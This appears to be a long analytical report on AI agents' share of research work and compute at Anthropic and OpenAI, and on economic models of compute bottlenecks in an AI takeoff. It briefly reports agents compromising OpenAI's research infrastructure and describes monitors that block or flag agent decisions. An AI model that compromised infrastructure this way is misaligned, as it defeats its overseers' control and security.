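- **Experiments only.** The figure would show who directs the experiments and nothing about how much labour each one needs. Agents could take over every experiment in the lab, pushing the share close to 100%, without the lab running a single experiment fewer. A compute bottleneck could be just as severe afterwards.
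- **Both.** The agents' inference in AI-led projects would be less than 12% of development compute, so even more would be left for experiments and training than under the inference-only definition. But a rising share would be hard to interpret, because it could come from more thinking by agents or from more experiments under their control.

Researchers also use Claude heavily in projects they lead themselves, and none of these definitions would count the inference for those projects. A 12% share for agents' inference in AI-led work would therefore understate the share of compute Anthropic uses for AI research labour as a whole.

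Anthropic's count probably includes both the AI research agents' own inference and the experiments they launch. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic discussed limiting the share of compute available to these agents. A limit on their inference alone would accomplish little, since they could still launch experiments of any size. This conclusion rests on the reported policy, and Anthropic has not given this definition itself.

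### The automation index

The same report measures AI-led research by the work done, without reference to compute. Its R&D automation index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). People and AI collaborate at AL3, and AI leads at AL4, meaning it can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise.

In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so at least 64% was collaborative. None of the measured work was fully autonomous.

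To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. It organised them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude investigated how staff and agents carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model then assigned its automation level.

Claude therefore helped measure its own contribution, and a model that shares Claude's habits of judgement could make the same mistakes in grading that Claude makes in investigating. 박정환 says an outside check would need, among other things, validation by a third party or by another company's model. The sample may also be skewed, because agents record nearly everything they do, while a researcher may choose a direction over lunch and leave no record of it in Slack.

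Such errors probably can't explain the whole rise from under 1% to 26%, unless the grading changed over the period. But the index is a poor guide to compute use. Tasks can range from writing a short script to tuning a training run on thousands of chips, so an AI that led a quarter of them could control much more or less than a quarter of the compute. If EconoTimes' 12% were correct and comparable with the index, AI-led work would use less than half as much compute per unit of work as the rest.

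The index also does not measure how much faster research has become. If Claude leads the tasks that were already quick, the work that determines when a model is finished may take as long as before.

### Human attention as a rival bottleneck

Anthropic's own explanation of what limits its agents is human attention. In June 2026 the company already described human code review as the constraint on its engineering, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and called this an example of Amdahl's law. The law gives the overall gain when only part of a process becomes faster:

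speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p* ÷ *s*)

Here *p* is the share of the original time taken by the part that improves, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes. If writing code took 70% of a project's time and agents do it ten times faster, the project goes 2.7 times faster. Even if writing code took no time, the project would go only 3.3 times faster, because the other 30% of the original time would remain.

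That 30% could be people reviewing the agents' work or experiments waiting for chips, and the formula gives the same result either way. A lab whose coding has sped up much more than its research therefore can't tell from that gap alone whether it is short of human attention or compute.

The October study by Wilmers and colleagues offers more direct evidence of a shortage of attention. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports that interactive agents in the research organisation worked 19 hours for every employee hour in August, compared with six across the company. It also reports that "meta-work", such as managing agents, had grown from 10% to 22% of work, and that interactive sessions spent about 80% of their time waiting for human input.

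Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, instead describes the 80% as the share of session delays that came from waiting for people. That would be a weaker finding, since delays might be only a small part of a session. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, writes that the agents spend more time waiting for people than working, which fits the Korean summary better.

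Waiting agents are less of a problem than they may seem. An agent that is waiting for an answer does almost no computation, so an employee has little reason to close it. Someone who opens ten sessions and attends to two will accumulate a lot of waiting time, even if the other eight were never important. Hochstein also objects that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

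The ratio of six agent hours to one employee hour also leaves out agents that run without an employee directing them, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), an account by the Chinese outlet Tencent Technology. If 5,300 employees each worked 40 hours a week, that ratio would imply about 1.3 million agent hours a week, or an average of about 7,600 agents working around the clock. Anthropic counted about 30,000 agents active at once in August on its most heavily used internal platform. Autonomous agents may explain much of the difference, though the 30,000 could also be a count from a busy hour or include agents that were waiting.

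Human attention limits autonomous agents less directly, because they do not stop after every step to ask for instructions. People still have to decide which of the agents' results to trust, and Anthropic delegates much of the checking to other AI systems. Its real-time monitors examined more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked more than 21,000, or about one in 47,000. Other monitors check transcripts afterwards and flag about 100,000 a week, of which people review only the 50 or so with the highest priority. Anthropic can therefore run many more agents than its staff could follow, but it has to rely on the monitors' judgement.

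Engineers' output of code has risen despite the limits on attention, though more code does not necessarily mean better models. Engineers made 5.1 times as many commits (saved changes to the code) as in December 2025. Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not. The adopters added much more code, and their coworkers were no more likely to delete or reverse code written by agents than code written by people. Because adoption was not random, as the researchers acknowledge, the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of the agents from that of the engineers who chose to use them.

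Anthropic's hiring is more consistent with a shortage of judgement than of people to do routine work. Its staff tripled in a year, but junior employees fell from 27% of new technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026. The company also greatly increased its compute over roughly the same period, and its compute expense in the third quarter of 2026 was 4.8 times that of a year earlier. This is some evidence that Anthropic did not see human attention as its only constraint, although many of the chips were used to serve customers.

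If human attention is the main limit, a small compute share for AI-led research might mean only that Anthropic had too few people to direct the agents. It would not show that more AI labour was useless. That limit could ease quickly, perhaps without any new chips, as agents become able to choose and check their own work. A compute bottleneck would remain, and might get worse as better agents proposed more experiments. So far, none of Anthropic's measured R&D work has reached the level at which people are no longer needed, so this possibility is untested.

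The two limits can also apply at different stages of the same project. A researcher may have too little time to read what 19 agents produce while the agents' most promising idea waits for a large block of chips. Company-wide hours include sales and legal work, so they cannot show which delay matters more in research.

### One week at one company

The compute shares come from a single week and could change a lot when a large training run starts or stops. Suppose AI-led work uses 12% of development compute in a week with no final training run. If a human-directed final run then takes 40% of the chips and all other work shrinks in proportion, the AI-led share falls to 7.2%, even though the agents haven't changed. A series of weekly figures would help separate such swings from a trend.

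July may also not be representative of later months. The index rose from under 1% to 26% in half a year, so AI-directed compute may have grown quickly too. Anthropic expects all these numbers to change if labs agree to slow down.

Anthropic chose the categories itself and had reasons to want attention for the figures when it published them. Evidence of rapid automation supports Amodei's case for a slowdown and may also appeal to investors. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) summarises a Guardian article in which outside researchers questioned the motives and framing of the October employment study, which came out shortly before the planned share sale. Such motives are a reason to want an independent check of the figures, especially in categories that depend on judgement, though they do not make the figures wrong.

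The total amount of compute is easier to check than what it was used for. An outside inspector could use electricity records or chip logs to confirm that a cluster had run for a week. Deciding whether a job was safety research, or whether an agent led it, requires knowing what the job was for. According to 박정환, checking the compute shares would require Anthropic to publish its category definitions with the figures, and someone to take a random sample of the work and rerun the classifier that categorizes it. Both steps are needed because the classifier could apply an unhelpful definition consistently.

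Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators from several organisations work inside the company. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key metrics, including those in the September report. Their access to internal processes, systems and data would be comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. With that access, they could trace a sample of jobs from the chip logs back to the instructions that started them and determine whether Anthropic's count of AI-led compute includes agents' inference, their experiments or both.

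Even when Anthropic gives outside evaluators access, what the public learns may depend on what it lets them publish. In an early example, Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's assessment to keep rivals from using it to speed up their own work, though METR could disclose that there were redactions. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, even for people who saw all of it. Detailed compute shares could also help rivals, since they might reveal which research directions Anthropic considers promising. Weekly figures for broad categories with fixed definitions would reveal less and still show whether agents were using a growing share of Anthropic's development compute.

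## OpenAI's research staff in 2026: spending on agents and a forced reallocation

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI reported that by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day on AI agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay. Researchers at the 90th percentile were using more than $7,000 a day. The company also described how it moved chips between models in August, when new security rules restricted work on the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra.

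### How long the agents ran

Before June, agents in the research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its staff worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. OpenAI counts eight hours as a workday, so this was about 25 hours of agent time, or roughly one agent per person running day and night. OpenAI published a follow-up in November. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents averaged 5.7 workdays per researcher in October, up elevenfold from about half a workday.

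The August figure measures only how long agents run, as Mink points out in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*. An agent that spends all night on a task adds the same runtime whether it succeeds or fails. But Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes the figure as more than three days of research output.

Failures were still common. Of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished 46% without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Better models probably explain part of the improvement, but researchers may also have learned which tasks to delegate.

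Agent use at the 90th percentile was nearly 12 times the median. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Those who work mainly on experiments may therefore use agents much more than the median.

Researchers interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' research judgement. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key pretraining insights for a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team to have frontier agents for three months. This compares AI labour with human labour, and asking how many chips they would give up would be a better test of whether labour can replace experiments.

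### More experiments, but also more chips

In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. The number rose as researchers used Codex more, but OpenAI notes that its available compute also grew significantly. The count depends on both the supply of chips and the size of the experiments:

experiments per researcher = compute per researcher ÷ compute per experiment

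Suppose a researcher has 1,000 GPU-hours a week and runs ten experiments of 100 GPU-hours each. If the company doubles the researcher's chips, the same person can run 20 such experiments, given enough time to prepare them. If the number of chips stays the same but agents make small trials easy to set up, the researcher can also run 20 experiments, at 50 GPU-hours each, though these smaller trials may be less informative.

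At OpenAI, more chips alone could explain a large increase, since the company's computing capacity, measured in gigawatts, roughly tripled from 2024 to 2025. But the two causes also depend on each other, because extra chips are useful only if someone writes the code for extra experiments, and agents now write much of that code.

Agents probably also helped researchers fix experiments faster. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for help with experiments that had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions because agents had taken over much of the troubleshooting. Researchers who can fix a broken run the same afternoon leave fewer chips idle and can run more experiments each month. The number of experiments per thousand chip-hours, broken down by size, would help to show how much of the record came from these gains.

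### Doubling every month

Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* estimates the growth of agent use with breakpoint fits, which allow the growth rate to change during the period. The monthly doubling therefore describes only the most recent part of the period.

Values from OpenAI's charts and reports give a similar rate. On Willison's (2026) reading of the September chart, the median was about $50 a day in April and $150 in June, stayed flat into July, and then jumped to about $600. The Rundown AI gives $2,400 for October. Each monthly figure counts as a mid-month value in the doubling times below.

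| Period | Median daily use at list prices | Doubling time since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | $50 | |
| June 2026 | $150 | 1.3 months |
| Mid-August 2026 | $600 | 1.0 month |
| October 2026 | $2,400 | 1.0 month |

OpenAI published the October figure after Epoch AI released its estimate. The October figure is exactly what monthly doubling from August would produce. Company-wide use of Claude at Anthropic grew at about the same rate.

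Willison guesses that access to Astra caused the jump in August, but part of it may come from a higher price per token. An earlier OpenAI study, which counted tokens instead of dollars, found that the median researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, doubling about every five weeks. Most of the growth in spending up to June therefore came from heavier use rather than higher prices.

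Median spending quadrupled between mid-August and October, but average runtime rose only 1.8-fold. An hour of agent time may have become more expensive, as researchers moved to costlier models or gave each agent more to read. Or typical researchers may have been catching up with the heaviest users, which would raise the median faster than total use. In that case, total use may have been doubling about every two months.

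### How soon agents would exhaust the budget

Estimating what the agents cost OpenAI in a year requires the mean spending per researcher, which heavy users can push far above the median. The two percentiles from August imply a mean of at least $940 a day, which is what it would be if the top tenth of researchers spent exactly $7,000 a day, the next 40% spent $600 and the rest spent nothing.

A log-normal distribution, which often fits quantities with a few very large values, gives a much higher mean:

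σ = ln(7,000 ÷ 600) ÷ 1.28 ≈ 1.92

mean = $600 × e^(σ² ÷ 2) ≈ $3,800

Here σ measures how widely use varies between researchers, and 1.28 is the number of standard deviations between the median and the 90th percentile of a normal distribution.

The table below assumes that the research organisation has 2,000 people who each work 250 days a year. The staff number is a guess. Because list prices include a profit margin, the table also shows the result if running the agents costs OpenAI half the list price. The last column gives the number of doublings after which agents would use all of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026:

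doublings = log₂($50 billion ÷ annual agent spending)

| Mean daily use | Valued at | Annual spending | Share of $50bn | Doublings to reach $50bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3,800 | List price | $1.9bn | 3.8% | 4.7 |
| $3,800 | Half the list price | $0.95bn | 1.9% | 5.7 |
| $940 | List price | $0.47bn | 0.9% | 6.7 |
| $940 | Half the list price | $0.24bn | 0.5% | 7.7 |

The higher mean, $3,800, is probably too high. Spread over 25 hours of runtime, it comes to about $150 per agent-hour. At $50 per million output tokens, the list price of Anthropic's Fable 5.1, that would buy 3 million tokens an hour, or more than 800 a second. Spending $150 an hour is still possible because agents also incur charges for the text they read. However, the table leaves out monitoring, which OpenAI estimates adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers, according to Mink.

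In August, then, agents probably accounted for at most a few per cent of OpenAI's compute spending. But if their use kept doubling every month, they would take up the entire $50 billion budget between early January and early April 2027. Errors in the assumptions would hardly change these dates. If OpenAI had 1,000 researchers instead of 2,000, for example, the dates would be one month later.

A growing budget would not help much either. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, OpenAI's compute spending is growing about threefold a year. Something that doubles every month grows 4,096-fold in that time. If the budget in the table's second row tripled every year, it would last 6.6 months instead of 5.7. More efficient chips and software would also add little. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6 times over the past year, while compute capacity grew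 2.6 times. Even if OpenAI's budget bought 4.6 times as much agent work each year as the year before, it would last only 7 months.

Growth has to slow well before then, because OpenAI also needs chips for its customers and for the experiments that its agents propose. If OpenAI limited spending on agents to a tenth of the $50 billion, the second row would reach that limit after 2.4 doublings, in late October. If the mean rose as fast as the median, the actual October figures imply spending at an annual rate of $3.8 billion at half the list price, or 7.6% of the budget. If the mean rose only as fast as runtime, the rate was $1.7 billion, or 3.5%.

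Median spending on agents could grow more slowly even without a shortage of chips. In August it was only 3.5 doublings below the $7,000 that the heaviest users had already reached, and by October it had doubled twice. Once most researchers work the way the heaviest users did in August, further growth will require new ways of using agents. The need to supervise agents may also limit growth, because in October more than two thirds of researchers already averaged daily peaks of at least four agents running at once.

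If growth in agent use slows because managers cap it to keep chips free for experiments, they presumably think an extra experiment is worth more than extra AI labour. If it slows because researchers run out of useful work to delegate, or of time to check it, the slowdown will be little evidence about whether compute is a bottleneck.

### What happened to Astra's chips

OpenAI's August restrictions on Astra are a natural experiment in how a lab reallocates compute, because they changed how it used its chips for reasons unrelated to the value of the research. On 7 August, after preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, the company required researchers to run it in more secure environments. In the following week, the GPU allocation to Astra-class models fell a further 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

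These percentages are enough to work out Astra's share before the change. If the share was *a*, then:

0.172 × (1 − *a*) = 0.85 × 0.592 × *a*

*a* = 0.172 ÷ (0.172 + 0.503) ≈ 25.5%

For every 1,000 GPUs in use before 7 August, the allocation changed as follows:

| | Before | Change | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 255 | −151 | 104 |
| Other models | 745 | +128 | 873 |
| Total | 1,000 | −23 | 977 |

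The total fell by only about 2%. The 85% offset is approximate, but a true offset anywhere from 80% to 90% would still mean a fall of only 1.4% to 3.2%. These figures cover only the reinforcement learning workloads that OpenAI analysed, so they don't show whether other work, such as pretraining, gained or lost chips.

Compute was evidently scarce, since researchers had other uses for most of the freed GPUs within a week. If OpenAI had had plenty of spare chips, the new jobs would already have been running, and many of Astra's GPUs would have sat idle. Researchers also told the company they had found other uses for the compute they could no longer spend on Astra.

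But OpenAI would have paid for the chips either way, so even a mediocre experiment was better than leaving them unused. The reallocation therefore shows only that the next experiments in line had some value, not that they were worth the price of new chips.

The timing also makes the natural experiment harder to interpret. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service it used for training. It then restored the service with tighter restrictions and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Astra's use was therefore probably already below normal by 7 August, so its usual share may have been more than a quarter.

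Most of the Astra compute between 20 July and 6 August went to testing the new safety and security measures. Some of the fall after 7 August may have happened because those tests had finished. Other teams had spent the previous weeks adapting their work to the restricted environment, so part of the 17.2% rise may have been a recovery that would have happened anyway.

The July shutdown affected a service that much of the training depended on, and reinforcement learning compute fell sharply while teams reconfigured their work. Under the August rule, researchers could switch to another model, and total compute hardly changed. A safety rule that covers only a lab's most capable model may therefore do little to reduce the lab's total research compute. OpenAI expects restricted compute to move to other research, and argues that debates about the pace of AI progress should consider how best to use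 that compute.

None of this shows whether research slowed down. Researchers had chosen to use those GPUs for Astra, so the replacement work was probably worth less to them. Assuming all the original work was equally valuable per GPU, the change reduced the value of the analysed work by about 6% if the replacement work was worth 70% as much, about 2% if it was worth just as much, and 15% if it was worth nothing.

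The record number of experiments in August suggests that the restrictions didn't leave researchers short of things to run, although a trial on a small model counts the same as one on Astra. The release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September doesn't show whether the restrictions harmed research, because much of the model's training presumably took place before them. Any lost research would be more likely to affect later models, and nobody knows how good those would have been without the restrictions.

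## Whether experiment compute limits research progress

The labs whose budgets are known use far more compute for experiments and other development work than for final training runs, but this doesn't show that a shortage of experiments holds research back. A budget share is price times quantity, divided by total spending, so it can be large because chips are expensive or because a lab uses a lot of them. Either way, it describes today's mix of chips and researchers, and doesn't show whether compute would limit a lab with the same chips and a thousand times as much research labour.

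*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a lab divides its money to get the most research from it, each input's share of the research budget equals the percentage by which research output would rise with 1% more of that input. If experiment compute takes two thirds of the budget, 1% more compute adds about 0.67% to output and 1% more labour adds about 0.33%. These figures hold only for small changes and could be completely different after a thousandfold increase in labour.

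### A model with a ceiling

To predict the effect of large changes, both sides use a formula from economics, a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = (a·K^r + (1 − a)·L^r)^(1/r)

Here Y is research output, or the pace of progress, K is experiment compute, L is research labour, and a is the weight of compute. r determines how easily compute and labour can replace each other, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − r). If the elasticity is 0.5 and a lab's wages rise by 10% relative to the price of compute, the lab would use about 5% more compute per researcher.

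Suppose compute and labour both equal 1 today, so that output is also 1, and labour then grows while compute stays fixed. If r is negative, L^r shrinks towards zero and output approaches a ceiling of a^(1/r). With a = 0.5, the ceiling is 2 at an elasticity of 0.5 (r = −1) and 16 at an elasticity of 0.8 (r = −0.25). At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes K^a·L^(1−a), which has no ceiling. At elasticities above 1, extra labour raises output even more.

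| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With 1,000,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,000 | none |

The middle three rows differ little when labour increases tenfold. A lab that had only seen changes of that size would struggle to tell whether it faced a ceiling of 5 or no ceiling.

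The disclosed budgets help to estimate a, because a equals compute's share of research spending when both inputs are scaled to equal 1 today. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that this share is between 59% and 75% at a leading lab. The 2025 estimates for OpenAI's development compute and research staff give 64%. Raising a from a half to two thirds lowers the ceiling from 2 to 1.5 at an elasticity of 0.5, and from 16 to 5 at an elasticity of 0.8.

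A large compute share makes any compute bottleneck more severe, but it does not show whether one exists. For a lab that spends two thirds of its research money on compute, a thousandfold increase in labour would multiply output by 1.5 if the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 0.5, by 10 if it is 1, and by 126 if it is 2.

### Evidence from four labs

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from what labs had actually bought. Their data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese lab DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. That gave them 27 observations, each for one company in one year. If a lab keeps its costs as low as it can, then:

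ln(compute ÷ staff) = elasticity × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

The elasticity can therefore be inferred from how labs respond to prices. If the price of compute halves relative to wages, a lab with an elasticity of 1 doubles its compute per employee, while a lab with an elasticity of zero keeps that ratio the same.

Whitfill and Wu ran this comparison in two ways and got opposite answers. When they measured compute in the ordinary way, the elasticity was 2.58, which would mean labour can replace compute very well. At that value, halving the relative price of compute leads a lab to use six times as much per employee. When they instead used the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, calculated as research compute divided by training compute, the elasticity was −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from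 zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the lab can also run more experiments.

The two versions disagree because compute became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. If the price of compute falls to a tenth while the largest training run grows a hundredfold, an experiment at 1% of the size of the largest run costs ten times more. Labs shifted spending from wages towards compute over the period. They were replacing people with chips if the relevant price is that of compute, which fell, but if it is that of a large experiment, which rose, they evidently could not do without the experiments.

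The result for large experiments is weaker. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of each lab's training compute, a ratio taken from reports on OpenAI's 2024 spending. But they measure large experiments as research compute divided by training compute, so the measure has the same value for every lab in every year. Because it never changes, the data can't be used to determine how labs trade it against the other input. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that this estimate could be badly wrong.

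The ordinary version has better data but is not robust either. Restricting the sample to 2020 and later lowers the elasticity to 1.49, with a large margin of error. Another way of calculating compute prices lowers it to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1 and implies a ceiling of about 30 for a lab that spends two thirds of its research money on compute. Whitfill has said that the elasticity may change over time. If it does, progress could accelerate for a while and stall once the elasticity falls below 1.

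Even so, past spending is evidence against a very low elasticity for compute measured in the ordinary way. Suppose a lab starts with equal spending on compute and staff, and its compute per employee then rises a hundredfold. At an elasticity of 0.5, compute should fall to about 1% of research spending, because chips would be so plentiful that an extra one would be worth little. Labs instead shifted their spending toward compute. Anyone who believes compute is a tight bottleneck therefore has to argue that the experiments that matter grow with the largest models.

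No later study has settled the question. Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), another economic model, mentions that experiment compute could be a strong complement to research labour but leaves its role for future research.

### The case for a bottleneck

Epoch AI's sceptics used estimates from other industries because nobody had a good one for AI research. In a passage quoted by Forethought, they cite an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. Using that value, they expect a software-driven takeoff to end before efficiency has improved tenfold. According to Forethought, economists' estimates for other parts of the economy correspond to ceilings between 2 and about 100.

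A stronger argument doesn't need a ceiling at all. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so a takeoff requires research output to grow fast enough to make up for this. Ho and Whitfill measure the returns to research, meaning the number of times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles once. They divide the growth of efficiency by the growth of the inputs, weighting each input by its share of spending:

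returns = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

The growth rates are continuous yearly rates, so 1.1 means software efficiency triples each year. The other two rates are for OpenAI's compute (1.3) and staff (0.85). In a software-driven takeoff only labour grows, and at an elasticity of 1 it contributes only its third of the total. The effective returns are then about 0.32, well below the 1 needed for the feedback loop to sustain itself. Ho and Whitfill's other estimates use the number of published papers as the input. Their central values are above 1, but all fall below 1 after the same correction.

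This conclusion holds even under a much more optimistic view of software progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho that efficiency improves tenfold a year. With the same growth in inputs, that would double the returns to 2.0, and a third of 2.0 is still only 0.67. The argument fails if the elasticity is above 1, because labour's contribution would then grow as labour became abundant. If the elasticity is below 1, the argument gets stronger. Whitfill and Wu show that a takeoff would then require each discovery to make later ones so much easier that progress would explode even with a fixed team of human researchers, which they find fairly implausible.

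Sceptics also doubt that small experiments can replace large ones. Josephson calls this a crux of the debate in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest article for Epoch AI, and argues that the most important advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. A commenter on the article's copy at LessWrong, a discussion site, replied that researchers first developed the three largest of those advances at tiny scale. The commenter accepted that the versions in today's models probably came from larger experiments, but thought it unclear how much the later refinements had added.

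A lab still has to confirm such ideas at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Gundlach and others, which found that pretraining algorithms improved about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year at the frontier. If much of the benefit appears only in large models, small trials will miss it. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest an explanation that would make compute less of a constraint. Researchers may have developed algorithms that suit large models because labs were building ever larger ones, and a lab with a fixed supply of chips might look for different algorithms.

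Time also limits research progress, even for a lab with plenty of chips. Ho and Whitfill point out that infinitely many brilliant researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because experiments take time to run and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The standard model of research growth does not include this limit. According to a July 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, limits on parallel work could delay a takeoff even after AI has automated research. More chips would ease the time limit only where they let an experiment finish sooner.

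### Getting more from the same chips

Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's reply to the sceptics, objects first to applying estimates from manufacturing to AI research. In those studies, labour per unit of capital typically changes by a factor of about two, while in a takeoff it would change by many orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, but automated researchers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Estimates over longer periods tend to find higher elasticities, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise around whichever input is plentiful. Davidson thinks AI researchers could reorganise a lab in days or weeks.

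These objections are good reasons not to trust a ceiling of 5 or 6 taken from factories. They don't show that the ceiling in AI research is high, since the estimate could be too high as well as too low. Davidson also argues that a maximum speed below ten times today's is implausible, given everything that abundant labour could improve. This argument is weaker, because the dispute is about how much those improvements would add.

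Better algorithms also let a lab run more experiments on a fixed stock of chips, but not near the frontier. If training becomes twice as efficient, the lab can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. If those were the experiments that mattered, a takeoff would increase experiments as well as labour, and the sceptics' model would hold the wrong quantity fixed. But the efficiency gain improves the lab's largest training run just as much. As Whitfill and Wu note, the ratio of research compute to the compute used in that run doesn't change, so the lab gains no extra experiments near that scale.

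Davidson answers that the largest training runs grew faster than the world's total supply of AI compute over the past decade, so the world has been able to run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments. If such experiments were essential, software progress should have slowed, and it did not. This is a good argument against the strictest version of the bottleneck claim. But a leading lab's own compute grew much faster than the world's, so the labs that made the advances may have run as many near-frontier experiments as before.

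Labs might also learn to do more with small experiments. The AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) expected abundant labour to help most with small experiments, because these mainly take time to code. But small experiments use little of the compute, as the Moshi logs show, so coding them faster would free few chips. The savings have to come from large runs that a lab can skip or stop early. One researcher warned that some techniques fail in small models but work in large ones. Training on human feedback, for example, might not have improved GPT-2, although it works with GPT-4.

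The idea that AI could choose experiments better was only a conjecture until *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested it directly. The study uses eight AI research tasks, on subjects such as selecting training data and pretraining language models. The model under test decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, while a separate, fixed AI agent writes all the code. Each attempt has one H100 and 40 hours of computation. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two attempting each task, and the best human attempt on each task became the baseline.

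The score is a compute multiplier. If an expert needs 20 GPU-hours to reach a result that a model reaches in 10, the model's multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

In the production model, making experiments more productive has the same effect as adding chips, so it raises the ceiling. If all of a lab's experiment compute became 2.3 times as productive, a ceiling of 2 would rise to 4.6 and a ceiling of 16 would rise to 37. Adding researchers of the same quality cannot raise the ceiling. For a lab short of compute, better judgement is therefore worth far more than extra researchers, and the *TasteVal* result is the best evidence so far that AI can supply that judgement.

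The tasks are still very different from research at a frontier lab. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and easily checked results, and no experiment could use more than one chip. A lab's best researchers also know their own models far better than an outside expert who has read up on a topic for 4 to 16 hours, so AI models' advantage over them is probably smaller. The multiplier measures time saved on one chip, not a reduction in the number of chips needed. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared final results regardless of the compute used, the models' scores relative to the experts doubled only every 14.6 months, with no recent acceleration. The rapid growth is therefore more in how quickly models reach a good result than in the quality of their final results.

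Forecasts depend heavily on how long the multiplier can keep growing. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts that automating coding will matter less and less, because labs will run short of experiment compute, and that any takeoff will come mainly from better research judgement. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into this model, the probability of a takeoff driven by judgement alone rose from 51% to 88%. The higher figure assumes that the trend continues and carries over to frontier research. One of the researchers Forethought interviewed thought that skill at choosing experiments has an upper limit, because the results are noisy.

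Davidson's last reply is that a lab needs only one route to better AI that doesn't depend on large experiments, such as improving the software around a model, fine-tuning or training data. The AI Futures Project likewise expects labs with vast amounts of labour to move towards research that uses less compute. Some of this would happen, since one interviewed researcher already considered fine-tuning limited more by talent than by compute. It is uncertain whether such work could carry progress very far without new pretraining methods, and a lab would presumably exhaust the easiest improvements first.

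Davidson concludes that the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1. He gives a 10% to 40% chance of a software-driven takeoff, which he defines as a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute (chips multiplied by software efficiency) in under a year without new hardware. He considers the difference between 0.83 and 1 unimportant until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But it matters sooner under the formula, where a 1,000-fold increase in labour raises output 10-fold at an elasticity of 0.83 and 32-fold at 1.

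The sceptics' strongest argument is that, unless labour can easily replace compute, a takeoff needs much higher returns to research than the available estimates show. The specific ceilings they propose are much less well supported. Of the replies to the sceptics, the argument that labs can choose experiments better has the most direct evidence. The replies about small experiments and more efficient algorithms both depend on how well results carry over to large models.

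### What researchers expect

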